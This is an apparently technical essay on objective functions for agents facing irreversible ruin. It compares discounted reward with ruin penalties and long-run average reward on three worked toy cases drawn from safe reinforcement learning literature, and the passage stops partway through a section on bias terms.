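# Objective functions for agents that face irreversible ruin

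## The problem of ruin and three test cases

An objective function ranks an agent's possible courses of action by assigning each a number, and the agent takes the one with the highest number. When the agent acts repeatedly, the ranking has to deal with losses that end all further action. In probability theory and insurance, such losses are called ruin. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives the examples of a gambler who has lost his entire fortune and cannot return to the game, and a species that has gone extinct.

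An agent can make up for most losses with later gains, as a firm can make up for a bad year with a good one, but ruin rules out any later gains. Yet an agent that refused every action with any chance of ruin could hardly act at all, since even crossing a road carries some risk. An objective function therefore has to determine, explicitly or implicitly, how much risk of ruin to accept for a given gain. Researchers in control theory, insurance, gambling and economics have defined this objective in different ways, and their definitions lead to different choices even in problems with only two actions.

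### Markov decision processes and absorbing states

The usual model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on agents that learn from reward. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which is a description of its situation, and picks one of the actions available there. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves the agent to its next state. This move may be random, so the model includes transition probabilities, which give the likelihood of every possible next state for each state and action. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state.

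"Markov" means that the current state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If a machine becomes more likely to break the longer it has run, the state must include its age or wear as well as whether it is running.

Sutton and Barto give the example of a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans. When its battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery brings in the most cans but may drain the battery completely. Someone then has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3, equivalent to losing three cans, and the robot starts again fully charged. If nobody rescues it, the robot stays where it stopped and never collects another can, and the example no longer determines a specific penalty such as −3 for draining the battery.

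The stranded robot is in an absorbing state, one that the agent never leaves. Textbooks also use absorbing states to represent the harmless end of a task. In Sutton and Barto's version, the absorbing state leads only to itself and gives only zero reward, and a robot that has escaped from a maze, for example, ends up there. Ruin means entering an absorbing state that counts as a catastrophe, whatever its physical form.

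An agent can still be able to move after it is ruined. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent cannot leave and that does not contain its goal. For example, a robot stuck at the bottom of a pit can keep driving in circles. Calculations can treat the whole pit as a single absorbing state if every position in it is equally worthless. Ruin also does not have to be large on a human scale. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, and their examples include a serious medical error and the crash of a robotic vehicle.

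### How a small hazard accumulates

The hazard is the probability of ruin in one step, given survival so far. It generally depends on what the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) models a patient's death as a hazard, where the probability of dying within the next time step depends on the patient's condition and the treatment the doctor chooses.

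Take a hazard of 0.001, one in a thousand, at every step. The agent survives the first step with probability 0.999 and the first two with probability 0.999 × 0.999. To survive 1,000 steps it has to come through 1,000 times in a row, and 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.37. The chance of ruin within 1,000 steps is therefore 63%. In general, a constant hazard h over n steps gives a ruin probability of

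1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

The multiplication is valid even if the steps are not independent. Plaut and colleagues point out that each factor is already conditional on no earlier catastrophe, so the product follows from the chain rule of probability.

Over short runs, adding up the hazards gives nearly the right total. For 100 steps at 0.001 each, the sum is 10% and the actual probability of ruin is 9.5%. Over long runs the sum is too high, because later hazards only matter if the agent has survived the earlier ones. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* compounds risk in the same way to explain flooding to homeowners. A house on land with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage.

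If the run has no end, the ruin probability climbs towards 1, and the size of the hazard affects only how long this takes. At a hazard of 0.001 per step, the agent is more likely ruined than not after 693 steps; at 0.0001, that point comes after about 6,900. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without ever being reset to a starting position, states that ruin is certain in the long run if the hazard stays above some fixed positive floor. Without such a floor, an agent that can keep making itself safer, fast enough, may well survive forever. For example, a hazard that begins at 0.001 and halves at every step adds up to no more than 0.002 over all time.

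Uncertainty about the hazard slows the accumulation of risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes a result that Sozou published in 1998. Suppose the agent does not know its hazard and spreads its belief over many values, following an exponential distribution with mean k, so that small values are more likely than large ones. Its chance of surviving t steps is then 1/(1 + kt). With k at 0.001, it has a 50% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, against 37% when the hazard is known to be exactly 0.001. For 10,000 steps the chance is 9%, against less than one in 20,000. The uncertain agent's chances are higher because it gives some weight to low hazards, which account for most of the chance of surviving a long time. Its chance of survival still falls toward zero as t grows.

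Much of the theory of learning agents leaves out this accumulation of risk. An agent that trains in episodes goes back to the start after each one, so with a hazard of 0.001 per step and episodes of 100 steps, its chance of failure in any one episode stays at about 9.5%. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much damage. The theory assumes either that every action is reversible or that somebody resets the agent, and neither assumption is safe outside the laboratory.

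### Five ways of writing the objective

The obvious objective, the sum of all rewards, fails for an agent that may live forever. A reward of 1 per step adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 1.2. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, note that infinite totals cannot be compared, so the sum does not favour the higher reward. There are five main alternatives to the sum.

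- Discounted reward with a penalty on ruin maximises the expected sum of rewards, including a one-time negative reward if ruin occurs, with each reward's weight multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.
- Long-run average reward maximises the expected reward per step in the limit of an infinitely long run.
- The ruin-probability objective, which comes from insurance mathematics, minimises the probability that ruin occurs at any time within a stated horizon.
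- Logarithmic utility maximises the expected logarithm of the wealth or resources that the agent is left with.
- A lexicographic objective minimises the probability of ruin first and uses expected reward only to choose between options that tie on it.

Discounted and average reward are the two standard objectives in computer science. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) presents both, without the penalty, as alternative ways to score the same infinite sequence of rewards. The lexicographic objective is named after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters match. In a small example from *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), the agent gives up a high reward on one side for a better chance of safety on the other. It goes for the reward only from a position where both directions are equally safe.

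These objectives come from separate fields. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) lists some of the related literatures on ruin in sequential decisions: risk-sensitive control, the Kelly criterion for sizing bets, classical ruin analysis, ergodicity economics (which studies growth along a single history) and safe reinforcement learning. Researchers in each field favour examples that suit their own objective, so a fair comparison needs problems that belong to none of these fields.

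### Cases A, B and C

Three small problems are enough to show how the objective functions differ. In each, the agent is either alive or ruined, and it knows every probability. While alive, it chooses an action, receives the reward for that step, and then faces the hazard of ruin. It therefore receives a reward even on the step that ends in ruin, and 0 on every step after that. An agent that faces a hazard of 0.001 at every step collects 1,000 rewards on average.

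| Case | Option | Reward per step while alive | Risk of ruin | Chance of ruin over an unlimited run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | 1 | none | 0 |
| A | Risky | 1.2 | 0.001 at every step | 1 |
| B | Decline | 1 | none | 0 |
| B | Accept | 1.2 | p, once, at the start | p |
| C | Safe | 1 | 0.0001 at every step | 1 |
| C | Risky | 1.2 | 0.001 at every step | 1 |

For cases A and C, the last column assumes that the agent makes the same choice at every step.

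Setting ruin at 0 affects how policies rank. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, which Sutton and Barto set as an exercise to prove. In their next exercise, they ask what happens if the task can end. The constant then matters, because the agent collects it only while it is alive. If we subtract 2 from both wages in case A and leave ruin at 0, the reward is −1 for Safe and −0.8 for Risky, and ruin becomes the best state available. With wages of 1 and 1.2 and ruin at 0, being alive always has positive value, and a ruined agent loses exactly the rewards it will no longer receive, plus any penalty we add.

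Case A is a repeated risk. At every step the agent chooses between Safe and Risky, which yields 20% more but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything to come. Only Risky carries this chance, so the agent controls its total exposure. If it plays Risky for 100 steps and Safe from then on, its chance of ever being ruined is 9.5%, but if it plays Risky forever, ruin is certain. No single choice of Risky looks reckless, but every step presents the same choice, so any reason the agent has to play Risky at one step will apply again at the next.

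In case B the agent takes its risk once, before the first reward. An agent that loses the draw collects nothing, and one that wins earns 1.2 per step with no further hazard. The probability p has no fixed value, so the objectives can be compared by how large a p an agent would accept under each. Cases A and B differ in the same way as state risks and step risks, a distinction used in the study of threats to humanity's survival. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* (2024), a wiki entry on an online forum for effective altruists, defines state risks as those that grow with the time spent in a state. Step risks arise in the passage to a new state and do not generally depend on how long the passage takes. The entry credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An asteroid strike is a state risk, since the chance of one by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029, and the entry names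 the risk from AI as perhaps the clearest step risk.

Taleb and colleagues make an argument that is a serious objection to treating case B as a separate case. They argue that someone who accepts a tiny "one-off" chance of ruin, survives, and reasons the same way about each later offer will go bust with probability 1, so any genuine risk of total ruin should be treated as if ruin were inevitable. The mathematics is right for an unending series of such offers, provided the chances do not shrink towards zero. But if the offer comes only once, the chance of ruin stays at p and the conclusion does not follow. Real decisions are often not that isolated. Case B stipulates that this one is, so that an objective's evaluation of a single gamble can differ from its evaluation of a habit of taking such gambles.

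In case C, no action is free of risk. Risky is the same as in case A, but Safe now has a hazard too, one-tenth as large. A critically ill patient faces this situation because no treatment brings the risk of death to zero, and so does anything that an asteroid impact could destroy. Both hazards stay above a positive floor, so every policy ends in ruin with probability 1, and the policies differ only in how soon. Within 1,000 steps, the probability of ruin is 9.5% under Safe and 63% under Risky. An agent that always plays Safe receives one-sixth less reward per step than one that always plays Risky, but its expected lifetime is 10,000 steps rather than 1,000.

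## Discounted reward with a penalty on ruin

The usual way to make a learning agent avoid ruin is to give it a negative reward when ruin occurs. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, describes the simplest version. The designer picks a negative number by hand, and the car receives it as a reward whenever it collides. Otherwise this term is zero, and the car's other rewards determine its behavior.

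With a discount factor of γ, a penalty of K counts for γᵗK if ruin comes t steps from now.

### The case for a single price

This objective combines reward and the penalty on ruin into one number, which standard algorithms for reinforcement learning (the training of agents through reward) are built to maximise. The alternative is to track safety through a separate signal with its own limit. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) object in *ROSARL* that this requires the designer to specify a second signal and change the learning objective, when a better reward function would do. There is some evidence that penalties work in practice. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) cites a benchmark on simulated robots in which penalty methods met the safety constraints and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems.

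An agent that discounts by the same factor at every step also has no reason to drop a plan merely because time has passed. It trades ruin against reward at the same rate in every decision, so it will not turn down a risk for a large gain and then take the same risk for a small one.

A penalty on ruin also lets people check how much risk the objective tolerates. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates how often a car would have to crash before its published reward function rated driving no better than staying put, then compares that crash rate with the risk people find acceptable. Most of the reward functions it examines fail this test. This is an argument for the approach, since designers can find such mistakes by arithmetic before any car is on the road.

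### Case A without a penalty

In case A, Safe gives a reward of 1 per step, and Risky gives 1.2 with a hazard h of 0.001. Suppose first that K is zero, so that ruin only takes away future rewards. (An insurance company that maximises the discounted dividends it pays out before ruin has an objective of this kind.) An agent that always plays Safe collects a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

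Let V be the value of playing Risky forever. The agent collects 1.2 now. With probability 1 − h it survives and faces the same situation one step later, which is worth γV today. With probability h it is ruined and collects nothing more. This gives

V = 1.2 + γ(1 − h)V, and therefore V = 1.2/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

At γ = 0.99, V is about 109, so the agent plays Risky. Its situation never changes while it is alive, so it plays Risky at every step until it is ruined. At γ = 0.999, Risky is worth about 600 and Safe is worth 1,000, so the agent plays Safe.

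The comparison can also be made for a single step. Playing Risky once gains the agent a premium b of 0.2 and puts a future worth γ/(1 − γ) at risk with probability h. The agent accepts if

b > hγ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the discounted value of the future is 99, and the agent accepts any hazard up to about one in 500. At γ = 0.999, the limit is about one in 5,000. The agent accepts the hazard in case A only if γ is below about 0.995.

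The agent with γ = 0.99 calculates correctly. The formula for V multiplies the discount factor by the chance of survival, so a hazard of 0.001 has the same effect as lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.98901. The agent already values the future as if it had a 1% chance of vanishing at every step, so a further 0.1% makes little difference. A reward at step 1,000 counts for about 0.00004 as much as the same reward now.

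The choice of γ therefore affects whether the agent accepts ruin, even if the designer didn't intend it to. People often choose a discount factor to make training stable or to match the length of a task. In case A, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the agent from one that is certain to be ruined to one that never will be.

### The penalty that reverses the choice

Now let the agent pay K when it arrives in the ruined state, one step after the gamble. Ruin then costs it K plus the value of playing Safe forever, 1/(1 − γ), both discounted by one step. The agent is indifferent when the premium equals the expected loss:

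b = γh(K + 1/(1 − γ)), and therefore K = b/(γh) − 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.001, the first term is 202 and the second is 100, so any penalty above 102 makes the agent play Safe. If the formula gives a negative number, the agent plays Safe even with no penalty. Raising γ to 0.999 has this effect, since the result is then about −800.

The hazard is in the denominator, so the penalty has to be larger when ruin is rarer. If the hazard falls to a tenth of its value, the agent can collect the same 0.2 for a tenth of the risk, and the penalty must be about ten times as large to stop it. At a hazard of one in a million, the penalty has to be about 202,000, although the most the agent could ever earn is worth 120. The table gives the penalty for several hazards at γ = 0.99, along with the largest one-off risk that an agent with that penalty would accept in case B.

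| Hazard of Risky in case A | Penalty needed to refuse it | Largest p then accepted in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 16.7% |
| 0.001 | 102 | 9.0% |
| 0.0001 | 1,920 | 1.0% |
| 0.00001 | 20,100 | 0.1% |
| 0.000001 | 202,000 | 0.01% |

A designer therefore has to know the smallest hazard that matters. With K at 102, the agent refuses a hazard of 0.001 but accepts one of 0.0009 for the same premium. Accepting that offer repeatedly forever also makes ruin certain.

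The agent also plays Risky either at every step or never, because it faces the same comparison at every step while it is live. With a penalty of 101 it always plays Risky, and with a penalty of 103 it never does. A designer who would tolerate 100 risky steps and no more cannot choose a value of K that makes the agent stop after 100.

Massiani and colleagues show that this is a general weakness of penalties. In their example, one action earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure, and the designer allows a small amount of discounted risk. The best policy within that limit takes this action with probability 0.1. At a penalty of exactly 10, every probability of taking it, from 0 to 1, scores the same, so an optimiser may fail every time or never. With a lower penalty it always fails, and with a higher one it never does. They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that permit some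 risk.

### The same penalty in case B

In case B the agent runs the risk p only once, at the start, and pays K if it loses. At γ = 0.99 accepting is worth 120(1 − p) − Kp, and declining is worth 100. The agent accepts if

p < 20/(120 + K).

With no penalty, the limit is one in six. The discount factor does not affect this limit because it scales both futures equally. With a penalty of 102, which is just enough to deter the agent in case A, the limit is 9%. An agent that refuses a one-in-a-thousand risk in case A therefore accepts a risk ninety times as large in case B.

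The two choices are consistent. In case A, the agent weighs the risk against the premium for a single step, which is 0.2. In case B, one draw secures that premium permanently, which is worth 20. If the loss from ruin is fixed, a gain 100 times as large justifies roughly 100 times the risk.

A designer who finds 9% too high can raise the penalty K. Setting K to 1,880 lowers the limit in case B to 1%, but it also makes the agent refuse any hazard above about one in 10,000 in case A. To set the two limits separately, the designer would need something other than a single K.

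A large enough reward can also outweigh any finite penalty. If the reward for accepting were 12 per step instead of 1.2, the agent with a penalty of 102 would accept an 84% chance of ruin. The guarantee therefore depends on a known upper limit to the rewards. An infinite penalty would remove that dependence, but it amounts to giving absolute priority to avoiding ruin, which is a different objective.

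### Ruin that comes late

Discounting shrinks the penalty K when ruin is delayed. At γ = 0.99, ruin at step 300 has a weight of 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049. Suppose one action makes ruin certain at step 300, and another has a 10% chance of causing ruin at step 1 but is otherwise harmless. The expected penalty is 0.049K for the first action and 0.1 × 0.99 × K, or 0.099K, for the second. The agent therefore treats certain ruin at step 300 as about half as bad as a 10% chance of ruin at step 1.

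A larger K multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so their order does not change. Counting the lost rewards does not change the order either. If the agent earns 1 per step while alive, ruin also removes future rewards worth 100, and that loss is multiplied by the same two weights.

A higher discount factor reverses this comparison. At γ = 0.999 the weights are 0.74 and 0.10, and the agent prefers the 10% chance of ruin. But the problem returns at longer delays. Certain ruin counts for less than a 10% chance of ruin at step 1 if it is more than 230 steps away at γ = 0.99, or more than about 2,300 steps away at γ = 0.999.

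Discounting can make permanent failure optimal even when no penalty is involved. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent incurs a cost at every step until it reaches its goal. The steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. The agent can also cycle forever at a cost of 1 per step, which adds up to an infinite undiscounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the cycle costs only 10 and the route to the goal costs 11.4, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal.

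One might reply that the agent in the delayed-ruin example had only bad options. If it also had a harmless one, a large enough penalty should make it choose that option, however late the ruin would come. Several theorems confirm this under certain conditions.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues study when a penalty on ruin guarantees safety rather than only encouraging it. Ruin can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a robot has driven off a shelf but not yet hit the floor. They therefore use the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy avoids ruin forever. Once the agent leaves this set, it will reach ruin in finite time whatever it does.

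They prove that when the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every optimal policy that starts in the kernel stays there. These policies also earn as much reward as any safe policy can, and raising the penalty further does not change that. They call the resulting measure of each state's value a safe value function, because acting on it is both safe and optimal.

The proof rests on two assumptions. The dynamics are deterministic, so the current state and action fix what happens next. There must also be a time T within which ruin always occurs after the agent leaves the kernel. In continuous time, the threshold is

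K* = (Rτ − V_min) · e^(T/τ) − Rτ.

Here R is the highest reward rate outside the kernel, V_min is the lowest value of any state inside the kernel under safe behaviour, and τ is the agent's time horizon, defined by γ = e^(−1/τ). The penalty has to grow exponentially with T/τ, the time to failure in units of the agent's horizon.

A deterministic variant of the test cases gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose that an agent can leave the kernel, earn 1.2 per step for T steps and then be ruined for certain, or stay safe and earn 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99 the doomed option is worth 120(1 − γᵀ) − γᵀK, and the safe one is worth 100. The agent stays safe if

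K > 20/γᵀ − 120.

This is the threshold from Massiani and colleagues with Rτ = 120 and V_min = 100, apart from the small difference between continuous time and steps. If ruin comes within 178 steps, no penalty is needed, because the agent would lose too much reward by leaving. The penalty has to exceed 288 for ruin at step 300 and 463,000 for ruin at step 1,000.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reach the same result in discrete time. They illustrate it with a car that is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. It has not hit anyone yet, but it cannot avoid doing so, and the collision must come within the time the car needs to stop. In their model the dynamics are again deterministic, and every doomed state leads to a safety violation within H steps. The ruined agent pays C at every step forever, and it suffices that

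C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. A charge of C per step forever is worth a one-time penalty of C/(1 − γ). With rewards between 1 and 1.2 and γ = 0.99, the bound becomes 20/γᴴ − 120, exactly the expression above.

They tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, where a fall comes quickly. They used H = 10 and γ = 0.99, which makes γᴴ about 0.90, so delay hardly affects the penalty. Their agents earned rewards similar to or better than those of the alternatives that learned without a model of the environment, with a fraction of the safety violations. Larger values of C reduced the violations further but slowed learning.

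Case A does not satisfy the first assumption, because Risky leads to ruin only by chance. The live state is in the viability kernel, since Safe never fails, and a finite penalty is still enough. But the size of the required penalty depends on 1/h, whereas in the theorems it depends on 1/γᵀ. A rare ruin and a late ruin both contribute little to the expected discounted sum, so the penalty must be larger to compensate.

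If the agent has a finite number of states and actions and its rewards are bounded, a penalty large enough for the smallest positive hazard is large enough for the others. A car that can pick any speed may have no smallest positive hazard. In that case, a finite penalty deters the car from taking risks only if the benefit of a risk shrinks at least as fast as the risk. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to random disturbances if some policy avoids ruin whatever the disturbances are. No policy in case C meets that condition.

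Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to stochastic environments, but it runs into the problem of delay. They want the agent to prefer any action that can keep the ruin probability below a limit p to any action that cannot. They assume that actions over the limit lead to ruin within H steps with probability at least q. Their inequality for C requires qγᴴ to be greater than p. However, they note that q cannot exceed p, and γᴴ is less than 1, so no penalty meets the requirement when rewards are positive. The agent may have to compare an action that risks slightly less than p at once with another that risks p some steps later, and discounting gives the later risk a smaller expected penalty, however large the penalty is.

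### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this problem by not discounting. They allow for chance and do not assume that a completely safe policy exists. Their Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty for which every optimal policy minimises the probability of ruin, whatever the other rewards are. In exchange, they compare only policies that are certain to end, in either a safe or an unsafe final state. Playing Safe forever in case A never ends, so their theorem does not apply to case A as it stands.

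Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time to reach a final state, over all starting states and all the policies they consider. The controllability C, which has nothing to do with the charge C above, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. For any two different policies, they take the state in which the chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference among all pairs. It has to be greater than zero. The penalty is then

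(r_max − r_min) · D/C,

or the worst ordinary reward, if that is lower still.

In case A, suppose the task ends safely after 100 steps. Two policies that differ in a single risky step differ in their chance of survival by about h, so C is about 0.0009 and D is 100. With rewards between 1 and 1.2, the formula gives a penalty of about 22,000. Without discounting, the agent has the most reason to take the risk at the last step, where it gains 0.2 and has no later rewards to lose. It refuses there if K exceeds 0.2/h, which is only 200. The factor 1/C corresponds to 1/h in the earlier formula, and the diameter D makes the penalty about a hundred times larger than this problem needs.

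The 2023 paper presented the formula as the exact threshold. A later version of the work, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), states only that diameter and controllability provide bounds on the threshold. It also proves that estimating the threshold accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler rule for practical use, in which the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. The 2023 paper tested an early form of this rule on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Three standard methods, two of them designed to respect safety constraints, collided relatively often. The same learning algorithm with the estimated penalty collided far less often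 but collected less reward.

In case A, the rule would set too small a penalty for very rare hazards. At γ = 0.99, no state is worth more than 120 and a ruined agent gets 0, so the rule would give a penalty of roughly 100 to 120. That is close to the penalty needed for a hazard of 0.001, but far below the 202,000 needed for a hazard of one in a million. The 2023 paper justifies the simplification by setting C to 1, which is correct for deterministic environments with a reachable safe goal. According to the paper, the penalty should rise in other environments as the agent runs into unsafe states by accident, but an agent that relies on accidents will learn very little about a one-in-a-million hazard.

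Some of the most popular algorithms also reward the agent for keeping its actions random (entropy regularisation), so it gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty then reproduces the safe policy exactly, although larger penalties can come arbitrarily close. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, the agent's most likely action in each state is also the most likely one under the safe policy. A designer can therefore remove the randomness after training by having the agent always take its most likely action.

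### Where zero lies

All these thresholds depend on how the reward for living compares with the reward for being ruined. If Safe pays r per step instead of 1, and Risky pays r + b, the penalty for case A becomes

K = b/(γh) − r/(1 − γ).

With r = 1, the second term helps the designer because ruin would deprive the agent of future reward. Subtracting 2 from both wages makes r = −1, and the term then works against the designer because ruin is now the better state. At γ = 0.99, this change raises the penalty needed to make the agent refuse Risky from 102 to 302.

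A higher discount factor now raises the required penalty. At γ = 0.999 the penalty must be about 1,200, whereas with positive wages the agent needed none. An agent that looks further ahead is more inclined to avoid ruin if it expects positive future rewards, and to seek it if it expects negative ones. The sign of the rewards also determines whether AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, would avoid or seek its own death.

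Designers often give agents a negative reward for each step to make them hurry. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a small example in which each step has a reward of −1, a safe goal is two steps away and an unsafe exit is one step away. If entering the exit is penalized no more than an ordinary step, the optimal policy is to go straight there. The agent walks to the goal only if the exit penalty exceeds 2. If the agent can also get stuck on the way, the negative step rewards add up, and the exit penalty has to be larger still.

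Massiani and colleagues find the same effect in a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target position and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. When the reward consisted of deductions for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to be at least 136.

A one-time penalty for ruin is equivalent to a bonus for each step the agent survives. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 102 has the same effect on the agent's choices as adding 1.02 to the reward for every step it survives. Standard simulated robot tasks often include such a bonus. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their tasks because it would have built part of the safety objective into the task reward.

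*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) describes a machine maintenance experiment that can be read as a case of a badly placed zero. The researchers simulated six bearings for 8,000 steps. Without maintenance, the bearings last between 515 and 2,803 steps, and failure is permanent. Running a bearing costs 1 per step and servicing it costs 25, and the researchers varied the penalty for a failure from 100 to 10,000. A planning program that treated failures as forbidden kept all six bearings running for a total cost of 49,176. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99, trained with deep Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, let all six fail at every penalty up to 5,000.

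Lee and colleagues suspect that discounting is responsible. Failures lie far beyond the 100 or so steps that carry most of the weight at γ = 0.99, so preventing them seems hardly worth 25. They call this explanation plausible but unproven, and there are reasons to doubt it. The agent observes how much life each bearing has left, so it could wait until the last moment and then give up 25 to avoid a penalty that is one step away and hardly discounted. Raising γ to 0.999 also changed almost nothing.

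A simpler explanation, based on the costs, is that a failed bearing costs nothing more to run. Running six bearings until they fail costs 7,534, while running all six to the end costs about 48,000. Six failure penalties of 5,000 raise the first total to 37,534, which is still well below the cost of the planner's schedule. The researchers also kept the version of the trained agent with the lowest total cost in evaluation, which at these penalties is one that never services anything.

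This explanation no longer works at a penalty of 10,000, because letting all six bearings fail then costs 67,534, more than maintaining them. The agent still lost 5.7 bearings on average. When Lee and colleagues raised the penalty during training to 100,000 per failure, it lost 4.7. The objective favoured maintenance at both penalties, but the agent had not learned to carry it out.

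## Long-run average reward

Under discounting, the choice of γ can decide whether an agent is ruined, even if nothing in the problem determines γ. Long-run average reward does away with the parameter. The objective, also called the gain, is

g = lim (1/T) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] as T → ∞,

the expected reward per step as the run grows without limit.

### Why drop the discount factor

Some problems have a discount factor of their own. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of interest rates and the chance that something outside the agent's control, such as a person switching off a robot, ends the run. In other problems, people add an artificial factor to keep the sum of rewards finite or to help an algorithm converge. Setting this factor too high slows learning, while setting it too low leads to a policy that does worse in the long run. Dewanto and Gallagher ask whether it is ethical to run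 such a policy forever. In their experiment on a small grid world, the lowest factor that gave the best long-run policy was about 0.83, but this value changed with the number of states and the rewards.

They also point out that researchers usually judge a trained agent by its undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps. Average reward is closer to that measure than discounted reward is.

Another advantage of long-run average reward is that delaying ruin no longer reduces its penalty. Certain ruin gives an average of 0 even if it comes at step one billion. An agent that earns 1 per step but takes a 10% chance of ruin at the first step has an expected average of 0.9, so it prefers that risk to certain ruin, however late the certain ruin would come.

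### Cases A and B

In case A, always playing Safe gives an average reward of 1 per step. Always playing Risky gives an expected total of 1,200, which averages to 0 per step over an unlimited run. The average is also 0 under any other policy whose hazard stays above some positive floor, because the expected total is then finite. Raising Risky's reward to a million per step would raise the expected total to a billion, but the average would still be 0.

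The agent therefore refuses Risky for every positive hazard and every finite premium. It won't even play Risky once, since a single premium adds nothing to the average while the hazard lowers it from 1 to 0.999. Unlike with a finite penalty, the designer doesn't need to know the smallest hazard that matters.

The drawback is that a tiny change in hazard can make the average jump. Risky averages 1.2 if its hazard is exactly zero, but 0 if its hazard is one in a trillion. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that the average can also jump when the policy changes only slightly, which causes trouble for algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. In case A, an agent that plays Risky once in a million steps and Safe the rest of the time averages 0, the same as an agent that always plays Risky. An agent that never stops exploring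 therefore can't raise its average by exploring less.

In case B, declining is worth 1 and accepting is worth 1.2(1 − p), so the agent accepts any p below one in six, the same limit as for discounted reward without a penalty. The agent refuses a one-in-a-trillion hazard for a one-time bonus of a million but accepts a 16% chance of immediate ruin for a permanent 20% raise, because a permanent raise changes the long-run average and a one-time bonus of any finite size does not. The objective is also an average over possible runs. With p at 0.1 it equals 1.08, but in any single run the agent gets either 1.2 per step or nothing. This gap matters more in games where gains multiply.

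A one-time penalty on ruin changes none of this, because the average of any finite K over the steps goes to zero as the number of steps grows. The designer would have to penalize the ruined agent by some amount C at every step forever. The limit in case B then becomes 0.2/(1.2 + C). A penalty of 1.02 per step lowers it to 9%, as a one-time penalty of 102 did at γ = 0.99.

### Case C and other ties

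Every policy in case C ends in ruin after a finite expected time, so every policy has an average reward of 0. A policy with an expected life of 1,000 steps ranks equally with one that has an expected life of 10,000. If the agent instead receives a reward of −C per step after ruin, the policies still rank equally, since each has an average of −C.

Case C is an extreme example of a general weakness. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that return gathered in finite time does not affect the average. In case A, an agent that sits idle for a billion steps and then plays Safe forever has an average of 1, the same as one that plays Safe from the start.

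Dewanto and Gallagher propose a different model for tasks that repeat, such as a game. They replace the absorbing state with a resetting state, from which the agent starts again one step later. The averages then differ, but in case A Risky has the higher one. Each life under Risky earns 1,200 on average and takes 1,001 steps including the reset, or about 1.199 per step, against 1 for Safe. Because ruin now only delays the agent, Safe comes out ahead only if restarting takes more than 200 steps. That is reasonable for a game, but an agent that will later face permanent ruin will have wrongly learned to treat it as a delay.

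Their main arguments for average reward concern recurrent problems, where the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its policy, so permanent ruin cannot occur. They list as one advantage that a single average applies to all states, which makes learning easier. In case A, however, the best achievable average is 1 for a live agent and 0 for a ruined one, so an algorithm that estimates one number for both misses the difference between survival and ruin. Grand-Clément and Petrik report that virtually all recent algorithms for average reward rely on strong assumptions about how states connect, some of which are NP-hard to check. The usual assumptions do not hold in case A.

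### Bias and the terms below it

The standard way to break ties is to look at how a policy's discounted value behaves as γ approaches 1. For γ close to 1, the value splits into

V(γ) = g/(1 − γ) + bias + a remainder that shrinks to 0.

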